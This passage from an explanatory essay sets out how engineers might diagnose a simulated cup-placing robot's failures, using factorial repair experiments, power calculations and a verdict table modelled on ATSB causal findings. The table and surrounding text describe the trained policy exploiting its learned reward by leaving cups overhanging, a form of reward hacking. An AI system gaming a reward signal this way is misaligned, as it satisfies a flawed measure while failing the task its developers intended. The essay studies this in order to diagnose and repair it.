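An earlier comparison by the same team suggests that scattered errors do little harm. They gave the controller random errors at rates measured beforehand, and the failures they counted stayed between 0.8 points below and 1.4 points above the level with a perfect judge.

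The cup engineers could do something similar with their votes, since the simulator knows which attempt was better. They would correct the wrong votes and reverse the same number on randomly chosen pairs. If success rises sharply, the location of the original errors probably caused much of the failure. This is a prediction, because Guan and colleagues shuffled a judge's verdicts on single attempts, not votes on pairs.

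### What can defeat the diagnosis

The most common problem is probably too few training runs. Suppose the cup robot's success rate has a standard deviation of 6 points between runs. The interaction combines four averages of five runs each, so its standard error is $6\sqrt{4/5} \approx 5.4$ points, and its 95% interval is about 1 to 23 points. With three runs each, the interval would be about −4 to 28. For an 80% chance of detecting a true 12-point interaction, the engineers would need about nine runs per combination, or 36 policies in total.

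Even with five runs, the 4-point gain from re-rating alone has an interval of about −4 to 12, so a team that tested one repair at a time could easily have abandoned re-rating before finding out how much it helps in combination with other repairs.

A repair may also change two things at once. If the side camera is sharper than the front one, the gain could come from the sharpness rather than the angle, so the engineers should also try a sharper front camera. *CriticHack* included this kind of control by rendering its images a second time without moving any objects back.

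Guan and colleagues found a more harmful example when they made a judge stricter. A higher threshold removes wrong acceptances, but it can also discard real successes that the controller needs to learn from. In one setting, the stricter threshold kept only about a third of the successes in the diagnostic test, and the final success rate fell from 91.4% to 72.8%. Someone looking only at that result might have concluded that wrong acceptances weren't a problem.

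A faulty measure of the true outcome can hide almost all of the improvement from a repair. Suppose the simulator counts any cup at shelf height as a success, including overhanging ones. The original robot really succeeds in 40% of attempts and leaves the cup overhanging in 45%, so it would appear to succeed in 85%. After both repairs, it really succeeds in 74% and leaves the cup overhanging in 12%, so it would appear to succeed in 86%, an improvement of 1 point instead of the real 34.

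Watching a sample of recordings should catch this. It also helps to check whether the conclusion depends on an arbitrary cut-off. For example, *CriticHack*'s main result held when the distance the wrong drawer had to move to count as opened was set anywhere from 5 to 40 mm.

Finally, the cause may be something other than these four. The fully repaired cup robot is still 16 points below the policies trained on the true outcome. The learned reward may give the optimiser too weak a signal, or the formula that turns votes into scores may not fit how people judge. The 600 edge pairs may also have been too few, so part of the coverage gap may remain.

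### A verdict that can say "not determined"

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) calls something a contributing factor if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened or been as severe, or another contributing factor would probably not have arisen. "Probably" means a likelihood of at least 66%. Its category for other factors includes those that probably did not contribute and those for which the evidence is inconclusive. When diagnosing a robot's failure, it is better to keep these two groups separate, because only the unresolved factors need another test.

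| Candidate | Evidence that it existed | Evidence of influence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | 3 overhanging cups in 400 recordings | Repair adds 18 points alone, 30 after re-rating | Contributed |
| Rater ambiguity | Side view changed 18 of 45 answers | Repair adds an uncertain 4 points alone, 16 after coverage | Contributed, mainly in combination with the gap |
| Overfitting | Almost none: 93% accuracy on training pairs, 92% on fresh ones | Not tested | Probably did not contribute |
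| Optimisation exploit | Overhangs rose from 12% to 45% in training | Overhangs end at 12% after both repairs | Contributed, through errors that came largely from the first two causes |
| Remaining 16-point gap | Repaired robot 74%, control 90% | Not tested | Not determined |

The verdict should also make clear what each cause contributed to. In the ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008), investigators judge each factor by its effect on the next one in the chain. This helps them find distant causes, but confidence falls with each link. If there is a 70% chance that the poor view caused the wrong votes, and a 70% chance that the wrong votes caused the overrating, each link passes the 66% standard, but the chance that both hold is only 49% if they are independent. The factorial experiment avoids this problem for the cup robot because it directly measures each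 repair's effect on final success.

For anything marked "not determined", the engineers should name the next test and the result that would settle it. Here they could double the number of edge pairs and keep the side view. If success rises well above 74%, part of the coverage gap was still open. If it stays near 74%, they should check whether the repaired reward model now scores the control policies above its own policies, which would point to a problem with training.
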